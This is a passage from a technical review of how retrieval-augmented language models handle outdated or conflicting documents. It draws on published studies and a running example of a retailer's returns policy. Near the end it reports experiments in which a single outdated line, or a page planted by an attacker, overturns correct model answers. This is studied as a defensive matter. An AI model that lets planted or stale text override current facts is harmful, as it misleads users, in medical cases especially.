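| Removing documents whose effective dates don't fit | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Filtering with the true dates supplied | 0.332 | 0.277 |

Adding dates to the query made the results worse, as did the strict filter. But filtering with the true dates gave the best scores, so the strict filter probably failed because the dates it relied on were missing, misread or too coarse. A document that a filter wrongly removes can't be retrieved, whereas a ranking method can tolerate a few date errors because a document with a wrong date may still score well on wording.

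Filtering by document date is riskier still. *NUGGETINDEX* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) tested a filter that kept only passages from documents dated within 180 days of the time in question. The filter cut recall from 49.7% to 0.2% on questions about Wikipedia facts that change over time.

TimelyRAG adds only two to three milliseconds per question. It improved nDCG@10 by up to 28.6%, and when GPT-5 compared final answers, it chose TimelyRAG's in 56% to 66% of cases and ordinary RAG's in 13% to 15%. The absolute scores remain low, and the test is artificial. A language model wrote the questions and documents, in Korean, and gave the documents clear amendment dates. The method should suit statutes and formal policies better than wikis or email, where people seldom write down when a rule takes effect.

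### Storing versions and changes

With date-aware ranking, every version is still in the search, and the system has to choose among them again for each question. The alternative is to work out how the versions are related when they arrive and store the result.

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) builds a graph with five kinds of node: subject categories, documents, versions, passages and changes. A language model reads the opening pages of each file to find its title and version, and software then groups the files and links successive versions. The change nodes come from published lists of changes. Where there are none, software compares neighbouring versions and the language model describes the differences. The model classifies each question as a request for content, a list of versions or a change. If the question names a version, the system searches only that version's passages.

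They tested the system on 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation. With DeepSeek-R1 70B as the language model, it answered 90 correctly. Ordinary RAG answered 58 correctly and GraphRAG answered 64. GraphRAG links the people, things and ideas mentioned in documents, but not the documents' versions.

| Type of question | Questions | Ordinary RAG, correct | VersionRAG, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
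| Content, no version needed | 40 | 35 | 36 |
| Content of a named version | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| What changed, and when | 20 | 5 | 14 |

Almost all of the gain came from questions about versions. Some were about changes that no document announces, such as which release removed a function. Ordinary search can't find such a change, but comparing the two versions reveals it. An employee who asks when the retailer extended its returns period also needs a record of changes between versions.

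VersionRAG depends heavily on its language model, which does the sorting as well as the answering. With the small Llama 3 8B, it scored 55% against 47% for ordinary RAG, and it did slightly worse on questions about changes. Building the graph for this collection cost $0.17, compared with $6.67 for GraphRAG. Customers don't ask about "version 7 of the returns policy", so the operator also needs a rule that a question without a version or date should be answered from the version now in force.

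A version number covers a whole document, although an amendment may change only one clause. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore store individual facts. Each record has a subject, a relation, a value, a validity interval, a link to the source, and a status of active, deprecated or contested. The interval starts at a date given in the text, such as "since 2019", or at the document's own date if the text gives none. It ends when a later revision drops the sentence or a newer fact replaces the old one. The search covers only active facts whose interval includes the time in question.

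This raised the share of retrieved facts that were valid at the right time from 84.0% to 93.1%, and lowered the share of answers with inconsistent facts from 16.1% to 7.2%. The paper reports no loss of recall, but its results show recall falling from 49.7% to 34.3%. Switching off the validity filter raised recall to 46.1%, so the filter removes useful facts as well as outdated ones. The test also provides little evidence of how well the system retires old facts, because only 84 of its 69,903 facts were marked deprecated.

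One of its rules replaces an old value with a new one only if at least two independent sources support the new value. This stops a single error from overturning an established fact, but it would suit an encyclopedia better than a shop. The retailer's 60-day limit has only one authoritative source, the policy page. If the system has the page's revision history, it can detect that the 30-day sentence was removed and close the 30-day limit's interval. If it has only two separate files, it marks both limits as contested, and a search restricted to active facts returns neither.

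Xu's system, SmartVector, instead attaches the extra information to each passage's embedding. Every passage gets a validity window, links to the passages it replaces or depends on, and a confidence value based on its source, from 0.95 for an official database to 0.30 for a chat message. The ranking score weights similarity at 35%, time at 25%, confidence at 25% and links at 15%.

On 138 questions about invented company policies, SmartVector ranked the right passage first for 61.7%, compared with 31.2% for similarity alone. A simpler mixture of similarity and time reached 66.7%, as did SmartVector with confidence removed. The test was small and used basic word matching rather than a modern embedding model. The results support using time but give no reason to add the rest of the score.

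The formulas also use age as a proxy for validity, which penalizes older documents that are still in force. The time score of a valid passage halves every 30 days, while an expired passage gets a fixed 0.05. After about 130 days, a valid policy therefore scores no better on time than an expired one. Confidence halves at the same rate. If nobody retrieves or rates the 60-day policy, the system classes it as dormant after 78 days, in the middle of May 2026. A policy doesn't become less true each month, so an operator who adopts this design should switch off the decay for documents with known validity dates.

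### A ledger of replaced facts

Yadav built a system, MemStrata, that avoids weighing these signals against one another. A language model turns each incoming statement into a subject, a relation and a value. If the store already has an active entry with the same subject and relation but a different value, a fixed rule closes the old entry's validity interval, links it to its replacement and opens a new entry. After the change on 1 March, the retailer's ledger might look like this:

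| Subject and relation | Value | Valid from | Valid to | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns period for standard items, is | 30 days | 10 June 2019 | 28 February 2026 | The entry below |
| Returns period for standard items, is | 60 days | 1 March 2026 | – | – |

Database designers have long stored the period when a fact holds separately from the time when the system recorded it, and the SQL standard has supported both since 2011. Searches about the present cover only entries whose period has not ended, so the reader never sees the expired 30-day limit, but an auditor can still look it up.

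On Yadav's four sets of unlabelled value changes, the ledger answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary RAG with or without a reranker. Part of that gap comes from RAG declining to answer. When it had to answer, plain RAG got 63% to 85% right. The ledger's advantage comes from its rule for replacing old values, because switching the rule off lowered average accuracy from 99% to 33%. On questions about facts that hadn't changed, the ledger did about as well as RAG.

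These results again come from the developer's own template tests. The rule works only if the language model describes the subject and relation the same way both times. If it writes "returns period" for one sentence and "refund window" for the other, the rule finds no match and both entries stay active. In a test with freely written prose, the model extracted usable entries for only about 44% of the changes. The ledger scored 62% on that test, compared with 74% for RAG with a reranker.

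Many changes also can't be reduced to a single value. When Yadav's software examined 707 real fixes to computer programs, it accepted only 130 (18%) as clean replacements of one value by another. A retailer that rewrites its conditions for proving a purchase has the same problem. In such cases, the system can mark any summary of the old text as out of date and fetch the current text. Yadav tried this on 40 artificial examples of changed program logic. The reader got none right with only the old summary and 97.5% right with the current source.

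### When an old statement comes back

The ledger relies on the assumption that statements arriving later describe a later state of the world. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) tested what happens when this assumption is false. The 130 clean software changes supplied an old value A and a new value B for each question. In one run, the system received all the old statements and then all the new ones. In another, it then received the old statements again, word for word, as if someone had reopened an outdated file. The correct answer was B in both runs.

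| Method | Normal order: correct (%) | Normal order: outdated (%) | Old text read again: correct (%) | Old text read again: outdated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 61.5 | 36.1 | 53.1 | 46.9 |
| RAG with the newest statements first | 50.8 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 73.9 |
| Ledger | 98.5 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 88.5 |
| Ledger with a guard | – | – | 97.7 | 0.8 |

Rereading the old text reduced the ledger's accuracy from 98.5% to 10.8%, far below that of plain RAG. The rule worked as designed. The old text gave a different value for a known subject, so the rule closed the correct entry and reopened the old one. Plain RAG was less affected because it never retires anything, so the current value remained available to the reader.

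Putting the newest statements first worked poorly even in the normal order. The system gave few outdated answers but attempted only 72 of the 130 questions, probably because recent statements about other subjects pushed out the relevant one.

An old statement can easily return in practice, such as when an employee restores a backup, a web crawler finds an archived page, or an agent opens last year's email about returns. Yadav's guard stops the system from reactivating any value that the ledger has already retired. It restored accuracy to 97.7%, although Yadav added it after seeing the failure and tested it on the same 130 cases.

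The guard inevitably fails when a retired value becomes correct again. Suppose the retailer goes back from a 60-day limit to 30 days in January 2027. The guard rejects "30 days" because that value was retired, so the system keeps telling customers "60 days". Yadav didn't measure this failure, but it follows from the rule.

No cleverer rule can avoid the problem with the same information, as a short proof shows. Suppose a system knows only the subject, the values and the order in which it received them. Consider two histories:

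- The limit is 30 days and then changes to 60. Later, someone rereads the old page. The system receives 30, 60, 30, and the right answer is 60.
- The limit is 30 days, changes to 60 and then returns to 30. The system receives 30, 60, 30, and the right answer is 30.

The input is identical in both histories, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in one. A more capable model wouldn't solve this, because the input doesn't show which history occurred. Adding the time the system read each statement doesn't help either, because a rereading and a real change can happen at the same moment. The system needs evidence that the value itself changed, such as a new effective date from the policy's owner. Without that evidence, the operator must assume one of the histories or have the system report that the answer is uncertain.

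Before accepting that evidence, the system should check where the announcement came from and whether that source has authority over the policy. If the words "this policy is in force again" in a document were enough to reopen an entry, the system could treat an outdated notice or a page planted by an attacker as current.

Keeping retired values can also make the reader's answers less accurate. In another test on the same 130 questions, Yadav gave the reader either the current value alone or a sentence of the form "was A; is now B". With the sentence, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 84.6% and the share of outdated answers rose from 0.8% to 14.6%, even though it was clear which value was current. A system that keeps old values should therefore leave them out of the reader's input unless the question is about the past.

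### What to record when storing a document

The evidence for each of these systems is thin, since most of the tests are small or artificial and were run by the system's own developers. But the systems all add the same information that an ordinary index lacks, and an operator can record it without adopting any of them. For the returns policy, the record might contain the following.

| What to record | Example | What it prevents |
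|---|---|---|
| Subject and scope | Returns period for standard items; opened electronics have their own entry | The 14-day rule for electronics replacing the general limit |
| Validity interval, and the date it depends on | From 1 March 2026, by date of purchase | A customer who bought a coat in January receiving the new limit |
| Dates of writing, storage and last reading, each in its own field | Written 12 February, stored 2 March, last read 4 December | A fresh copy of an old file passing for a new rule |
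| Link to the version it replaces | Replaces version 6 | Both versions remaining active |
| Reason for the entry | Change approved by the policy team | A rereading being mistaken for a return to the old limit |
| Texts that depend on it | Help page, delivery page, stored answers | Copies of the old limit surviving elsewhere |

The best time to record a change's effective date and the rule it replaces is when someone publishes the change, because that person knows both. Two or three required fields in the publishing form will give more reliable data than having a language model extract it from the finished page months later. When the system reads a text it already has, it should update only the date of last reading.

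For an existing archive, the operator will have to extract dates and links automatically and should mark them as inferred. The system can filter strictly on confirmed validity dates. It is safer to give inferred dates a moderate effect on ranking, because a mistake then lowers a document in the results instead of removing it. If nobody knows when a rule took effect, the date field should stay empty. Filling it with the upload date would create the kind of false date that stopped Ahmed and colleagues' reranker from ever choosing the current document.

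## Getting the model to use a document that contradicts its memory

Suppose the search and the dates both work, and the model receives only the current policy, with its 60-day limit, but its memory still contains the old 30-day limit. Most current models will answer "60 days" in this simple case. They are less reliable when the conversation already contains the old answer, when another passage repeats it, or when they must combine the new fact with something from memory.

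### Why the early studies disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced that answer throughout the supporting passage. In one passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They gave the altered passages to T5, a language model they had trained to answer questions from retrieved text, and counted only questions it had answered correctly before the swap. Their measure is the memorization ratio:

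M = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

The ratio excludes replies that match neither answer. T5's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set. Larger versions stuck to the memorized answer more often, with the ratio rising from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked each model a question without documents, recorded its answer, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different one. They kept only questions where a separate model classified the passage as supporting the new answer, and where the tested model repeated its original answer when shown the supporting text it had written. When given two passages that both contradicted its memory, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7%, and GPT-4 had one of 8.9%.

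Much of the gap comes from the quality of the passages. When Xie and colleagues tried the older method on their models, the models kept answering from memory. One swapped passage described London as the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which is reasonable because the passage still contains clues to the old answer that a fluent passage written from scratch would not.

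But passage quality can't fully explain T5's reliance on memory. When neither the question nor its answer had appeared in T5's training set, the ratio was only 1.5%, although the swapped passages were just as awkward. T5 relied on memory mainly for answers it had been trained on. Longpre and colleagues also found that T5 relied more on memory when they trained it with poorly matched passages, presumably because it had learned that passages often don't help.

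Fouilhé and colleagues more recently tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Replacing a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the passage's answer more probable in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Irrelevant text sometimes had the same effect. With Pythia 2.8B, an older research model, putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same kind of filler lowered that share by up to 39 points. So if a model follows a passage more often after someone lengthens it, the meaning of the added text isn't necessarily the reason.

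### One old passage can undo the new ones

In the second half of their experiment, Xie and colleagues mixed passages that agreed with the model's memory with passages that contradicted it. This half matters more to anyone whose index contains conflicting documents.

| Passages that agree with memory | Passages that contradict it | ChatGPT keeps its answer (%) | GPT-4 keeps its answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
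| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 |

When given one old passage and two new ones, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer half the time. For questions about the most popular subjects, that share reached 80% when the model saw evidence for both sides. These models date from 2023, so the percentages have probably changed. The retailer should still find the forgotten delivery page that mentions 30 days, because it supports the model's outdated memory.

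The old value can also cause errors if it appears in the new document. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) cites an experiment with real documents in which models updated their answers more reliably than artificial tests suggest, but were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text. Yadav's result with "was A; is now B" is consistent with this. A policy page for customers is therefore safer if it gives the 60-day limit and the history is on another page.

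### Reading the new fact and reasoning with it

Zheng and colleagues used edited textbooks to test how well reader models handle different tasks when given the right passage. They tested 16 models, eight of which appear in the table. All are from 2024 or earlier.

| Reader | Simple Direct (%) | Multi-hop Direct (%) | Multi-hop Distant (%) | Multi-hop Implicit (%) | Distant Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
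| Llama 3 8B | 90.3 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 63.6 | 49.4 |
| Mistral Small | 87.9 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| Mistral Large | 83.9 | 83.5 | 87.3 | 82.3 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.6 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.7 | 78.7 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 81.3 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 | 83.7 | 73.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.1 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 86.3 | 78.9 |

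The models had little trouble linking several facts from the passage, even when the facts were far apart. Their accuracy fell when they had to combine an edited fact with one from memory. GPT-4o dropped from 92% on the simplest questions to 70% on the hardest type, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, dropped from 95% to 79%. The remembered facts are well known, so the models are unlikely to have failed because they didn't know them. A model may instead recall the whole original chain at once, from uranium ores to Marie Curie, without taking account of the link that the passage changed.

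Some stronger models did worse than weaker ones when the answer was in the passage. On the three question types that need no outside knowledge, Mistral Small averaged 88.8% and Mistral Large 84.9%, a difference too large to be due to chance. On the two implicit types, which do need it, Mistral Large led by about 10 points. This fits the findings of Longpre and colleagues, who tested T5, and Fouilhé and colleagues that larger models tend to favour memory. A model with more knowledge can more often supply what the passage leaves out, but it also has more old answers in memory that it may use instead of the passage.

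Combining new and remembered facts is still an open research problem. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) tests models including GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini on Wikipedia facts, code and mathematics to examine how they fail at multi-step reasoning with conflicting knowledge. An operator can avoid some of these failures by stating the consequences of a new fact in the document. If the returns page gives the new warehouse as "Rotterdam, the Netherlands", the model no longer has to supply the country.

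For their questions about Wikipedia facts, Tang and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B the ideal passage, a single sentence containing the current answer. It answered 86.9% of single-fact questions correctly when the fact was stable, 83.5% when it was entirely new, and 75.2% when it had changed. It gave an outdated answer for another 8.2% of the changed facts, about equal to the gap between its scores on new and changed facts.

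An 8-billion-parameter model has memorized few of these facts. Without documents, it gave an outdated answer to only 17.7% of the questions, and with the passage it did so for 8%. If that 8% came from the same questions, the model kept its old answer nearly half the time when it had one. Mistral 7B's figures give almost the same fraction. Some of the outdated answers may have come from the passage, since a sentence about a player's new club can also name the old one.

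### When the instructions decide

Sun and colleagues argue that much of the confusion in this research comes from treating all tasks as the same. They first identified the answers each model consistently gave from memory, then tested the same conflict between passage and memory in different tasks. Conflicts had little effect on copying a sentence from the passage, which requires almost no knowledge. Answering from the passage in different words was harder. Although instructed to use only the passage, all the models did worse when it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages that contradicted its memory than on passages that agreed with it.

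The implausible passages made claims such as that a dance party caused the grooves on a moon of Mars, so those 31 points are a poor guide to how a model handles an ordinary change of policy. The opposite task is more relevant to the retailer. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if it also saw a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge. A plausible passage strongly influences the model's answer, which helps when the passage is current.

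*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting results. It proposes that when the model sees only a passage and a question, the outcome depends mainly on the passage's quality. When the remembered answer is also involved, for instance because the model has just given it, the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. In this scheme, an explicit instruction about which source to use can override both factors.

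The test used 450 questions, mostly about directors, authors and other details of creative works, each paired with a one-sentence false statement. The table shows how often the models followed the statement. The last column covers only 100 of the questions.

| Model | Statement alone (%) | After the model has given its own answer (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
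| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 51 |

When the prompt told all five models to use only the document, they did so essentially every time. Sun and colleagues measured losses under a similar instruction, but here the document stated the answer in one plain sentence, so the task was closer to copying.

The results support the scheme's claims about the instruction and a previous answer better than its claim about passage quality. The instruction clearly matters, since it changed the outcome by 29 to 94 points with everything else equal. A previous answer also matters for four of the five models, although about a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in that condition gave neither answer, so it often hedged rather than repeating its old one. The claim about passage quality depends on the contrast between Longpre's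 and Xie's results, because Jeripity Venkata never compared good and bad passages on the same questions. Jeripity Venkata also gives Longpre's result as 47% of answers kept across seven models, but that figure doesn't appear in Longpre's paper, where the ratio varies widely with the model and the questions.

The middle column describes a common situation for the retailer. A customer asks a general question, the model answers "30 days" from memory, and the system searches only when the customer asks for details. The model's earlier reply then competes with the policy. Searching before the first answer prevents this, and so does removing an unsupported answer from the conversation before the model sees the policy.

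Conflicts can also distort test grading when a model is the grader. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether free-text answers matched the answer key, and compared its verdicts with human ones on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.90 between the humans and averaged 0.79 between the humans and GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the key because the answer also repeated the passage's dangerous advice about toothache. A model that learned "30 days" in training might likewise mark "60 days" wrong even when it matches the key, so a plain comparison with the key is safer for short answers.

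### Which facts resist

Facts about popular subjects are harder to override in most tests. In Jeripity Venkata's test, after Claude had given its own answer, it switched to the false statement for 95% of the questions about obscure subjects but only 72% of those about popular ones. Part of this difference arises because models often have no firm answer to the obscure questions. Without documents, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of all the questions correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues found the link with popularity in 17 of 31 models, but it disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts securely.

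How often a fact changes may matter more than its popularity. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments that compared static, changing, and disputed facts. Models accepted altered versions of static facts more readily than new values for facts that change regularly. Operators would want the reverse, because the changing facts are the ones that need documents. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but measured change by counting all edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, and used facts such as a film's director, which don't change. A large retailer's returns limit is both widely quoted and revised from time to time, so the retailer should test directly whether the model uses the limit in the document.

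Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read. In real evidence collected for fact-checking, conflicts were rarer and models rejected the text less often. The models relied most on assertive, direct passages that closely resembled the question, and followed long passages less faithfully. That suggests putting "You have 60 days to return an item" near the top of a short page instead of in the fourth clause of the general terms.

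### What happens inside the model

Researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it uses the document or its memory. Much of this work studies attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads mainly copy from the prompt and others mainly recall facts from memory, so a method could in principle switch off the "memory heads". Another explanation involves the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Research that Jeripity Venkata summarises found that these layers can overwrite what the heads have copied from the passage.

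The division is less clear than the names suggest. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, and in which the combined effect of several interventions was not the sum of their separate effects. Augenstein's group found that removing most neurons in the feed-forward layers they studied didn't change the predictions much, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those neurons hold most of the knowledge.

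Fouilhé and colleagues also tracked the layer at which the model's preference between the two answers becomes detectable. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word, then compared the probability of a country's remembered capital with that of the false one in the prompt. In every model family, the two probabilities diverged decisively only in the second half of the layers. This doesn't show what causes the preference.

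A model's preference can also change with the wording of the question and with further training. With the same model and the same false statement, rewording the question changed the share of answers drawn from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Further training after the main run reduced reliance on memory by 13 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. An operator who changes the prompt template or installs a new version of the model should therefore repeat the test.

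### Asking for the sentence first

Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques for making models use their context, from prompts to changes inside the network, and found that none was clearly the best. Prompting is the easiest to try because it works with any model.

Zheng and colleagues' two-step prompt, which has the model find the relevant sentence before it answers, removed about a third of GPT-4o's errors. This probably works because the model has already written down the new fact when it answers, so answering is closer to copying. An operator can also show the sentence to the customer, or have software check that it occurs in the passage.

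Repeating a passage has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues lengthened conflicting passages by adding an explanation of the disagreement or by repeating the text. When the task was to answer from the passage, repetition helped about as much as the explanations, or more. The remaining errors tended towards whichever answer appeared most often, so this method depends on repeating the right passage.

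Asking a model to check its answer against its memory is a mistake when a document contradicts that memory. When Tang and colleagues tried it after supplying the ideal sentence, Llama's accuracy on changed facts fell from 75.2% to 53.8%. Even asking the model to check against the same sentence lowered accuracy slightly, to 72.9%. The effect of such prompts is hard to predict. In *FutureBench* (2026), a "verify" prompt led o4-mini to replace correct answers with false ones from the passage.

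*FaithfulRAG* (2025) extends the two-step idea by identifying the individual facts on which the passage and the model's memory disagree, then having the model reason about them before it answers. The paper reports better results than earlier methods. For a single number such as a returns limit, quoting the sentence gives much of the same benefit with less computation.

### Amplifying the passage during decoding

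A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one, a process called decoding. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice at each step, once with the passage and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

new score = p(token | passage and question)^(1 + α) / p(token | question)^α

The software then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. If α is 0, nothing changes. A higher α gives more weight to whatever the passage made more likely.

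Suppose the retailer's model gives "30" a probability of 0.9 without the passage and 0.6 with it, while "60" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Ordinary decoding would still favour "30". With α = 1, the calculation is:

- "30": 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4
- "60": 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6

After rescaling, "60" has a probability of 80%. The passage had already made "60" more likely, but not by enough, and the formula increases its probability further. If the passage had not affected the model, the probabilities with and without it would be identical and the formula would change nothing.

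Dividing by a small probability can also give a nonsensical token a high score. A token with a probability of 2% with the passage and 0.01% without it would score 0.02² / 0.0001 = 4, more than either limit. An implementer can prevent this by considering only tokens that are fairly likely with the passage.

*Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) tested a related method on passages with swapped names and reports that it resolved such conflicts effectively. However, that test rewards any increase in reliance on the passage, and the formula treats current and outdated passages the same way. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that the performance of contrastive decoding collapses when the context is wrong. The method also roughly doubles the computation for each token and needs the model's full set of probabilities, so it mainly suits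 operators who run an open model themselves.

### Training on conflicts

Longpre and colleagues tried a more lasting remedy, which was to change T5's training data. They took retrieved passages that contained the right answer, replaced it with a different one, and added these examples to the training set with the new answer marked as correct. The added examples equaled a quarter of the original set. Training on them taught T5 to answer from the passage, even when it had learned a different answer to the question.

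| Questions | Memorization ratio before (%) | After (%) | Correct on unaltered passages before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| New, but with answers seen in training | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| New, with new answers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| From news articles | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

T5 also became better at reading unaltered passages about unfamiliar topics, so it had learned more than to repeat swapped names. It lost 6 points on the questions it had trained on, probably because it could no longer rely on memorized answers. This is a good tradeoff for a system whose documents change.

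T5 is tiny by current standards, and the models in Jeripity Venkata's test already follow a lone statement 85% to 99% of the time without training on conflicts. Such training is most likely to help a small open model that fails the operator's own test. The training examples should resemble real amendments, with every related statement changed to match, because T5's training passages had the same leftover clues as the swapped test passages.

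### Giving the model a conflict signal

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, try to tell the model how far to trust each source. Their system, TCR, adds three numbers to the prompt:

1. One encoder, or embedding model, scores whether the question and the passage concern the same subject.
2. A second encoder scores whether they are factually consistent.
3. A third score estimates whether the model can answer the question from memory.

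A small network converts the numbers into vectors that the reader receives before the text. Training adjusts this network and 20 extra prompt vectors but not the reader, and these additions amount to 0.3% of the reader's parameters.

Ordinary embeddings confuse contradictions with repeats, as Yadav's measurements showed, so Ye and colleagues trained the two encoders differently. For each statement, they used GPT-4o to help create a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. They trained the first encoder to place both the paraphrase and the contradiction near the original, and the second to keep only the paraphrase near it.

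With Llama 3 8B, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3%, against 71.2% for prompting and 79.1% for the best competing method in that comparison. It raised the recovery of missing knowledge by 21.4 points over prompting and reduced wrong answers caused by misleading passages by 29.3 points. On real search questions, it beat the next best system by 3.6 points.

The gains cover both directions, which few other methods achieve, but the explanation is incomplete. The published formulas compare the passage with the question, and a question such as "How many days do I have?" states no fact that a passage could contradict. Only the third score concerns the model's memory, and it reflects the model's prediction of whether it can answer, not the answer it would give. The system may have learned to recognise suspicious passages more than conflicts between a passage and the model's memory.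 An operator could detect these conflicts more directly by asking the model the question without documents and comparing its answer with the one it gives from the passage.

### Updating the model as well

If the model learned the new fact, its memory would no longer contradict the document. Tang and colleagues tried two ways of teaching it. Continued pre-training has the model predict the text of the documents word by word. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on questions and answers that Llama wrote from the documents. The table shows the share of current answers, followed by the share of outdated ones, for Llama 3.1 8B on changed facts.

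| Training | No documents (%) | Ideal sentence supplied (%) | Passages found by Contriever (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 / 17.7 | 75.2 / 8.2 | 49.0 / 23.7 |
| On the documents | 8.8 / 19.3 | 71.0 / 12.4 | 44.1 / 29.0 |
| On questions and answers | 8.5 / 19.6 | 80.8 / 7.8 | 57.2 / 22.1 |
| On questions and answers, then the documents | 10.3 / 20.9 | 74.9 / 10.8 | 47.3 / 26.8 |

Neither kind of training taught the model much. When it answered without documents, the best combination raised the share of current answers by only 3.3 points, and the share of outdated answers rose by as much. Training on the documents alone made Llama worse at using a current passage. Biographies mention former clubs and offices as well as present ones, so the training may have strengthened the old facts along with the new. Mistral 7B didn't show the same loss, so the harm isn't inevitable.

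Training on questions and answers did help when the model also had documents. Llama gained 5.5 points with the ideal sentence and 8.2 with retrieved passages, and Mistral gained 8.3 and 9.4. Llama remembered hardly any more of the new facts, so most of its gain must have come from reading passages better or from phrasing answers in the form that exact-match scoring accepted.

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared retrieval and learning on real events in chronological order. Most existing methods struggled, including plain RAG and several that train the model. The trained models forgot earlier knowledge, and answers became inconsistent about time. Liu and colleagues propose a method that requires no further training and arranges the retrieved evidence into a graph of how each event developed.

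Retraining the model every time a policy changes therefore seems wasteful. Fine-tuning it once to answer questions from supplied passages is more promising, because that skill remains useful after the 60-day limit changes.

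## Preventing outdated text from overturning correct answers

Models rely more on the text they receive, even when it is out of date, if they are asked to quote the passage first, if decoding amplifies the passage, or if they are told to follow the document. In September 2026, Ahmed and colleagues measured how often outdated text overturns an answer that the model would otherwise get right, and tested possible ways to prevent this.

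### What one outdated line does

The dataset contains 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. In one medical case, standard advice was to routinely give beta-blockers after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump normally, but later guidance narrowed or withdrew that advice. Each case has a question, a current answer, an outdated answer and an official source.

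The researchers first put the medical questions to 12 models without documents. Accuracy was 88% to 100% on reversals from long before the models' training and 61% to 90% on recent ones. They then tested poisoning on four open models and on GPT-5.5, counting only the questions that each model had answered correctly without documents.

The outdated document was a single line with a year and the old recommendation. The retailer's equivalent would be "Retrieved documentation from 2024: customers may return items within 30 days." When given the outdated medical line with no instruction about how to use it, Qwen2.5-7B changed 19 of its 51 correct answers to wrong ones (37%), and Llama 3.1 8B changed 16 of its 53 (30%). When the researchers told the models to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge, these numbers rose to 38 (75%) and 35 (66%). In each model, the instruction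 made another 19 answers wrong and corrected none.

Labeling the document "most current" also raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, even without the instruction, but had little effect on Llama. Many prompt templates introduce search results as "the latest information". Operators should remove such wording unless the system has checked that it is true.

The next table compares the plain line with the same line labelled "most current" and accompanied by the instruction. The medical figures for Qwen2.5-7B differ by a point from those above because this comparison covers 50 questions instead of 51.

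| Subject | Qwen 7B, plain (%) | Qwen 7B, told to follow (%) | Qwen 72B, told to follow (%) | Llama 8B, plain (%) | Llama 8B, told to follow (%) | Llama 70B, told to follow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36 | 76 | 85 | 30 | 66 | 91 |
| Law | 44 | 62 | 61 | 17 | 20 | 35 |
| Software | 29 | 35 | 25 | 16 | 29 | 17 |
| Platform policy | 41 | 54 | 41 | 15 | 42 | 41 |

Medicine is the worst case, so its percentages are a poor guide to other subjects. Each result outside medicine is based on only 37 to 75 questions, and some of the increases are tiny. For example, Llama 8B lost 10 of 60 legal answers with the plain line and 12 with the instruction. Larger models were not consistently safer.

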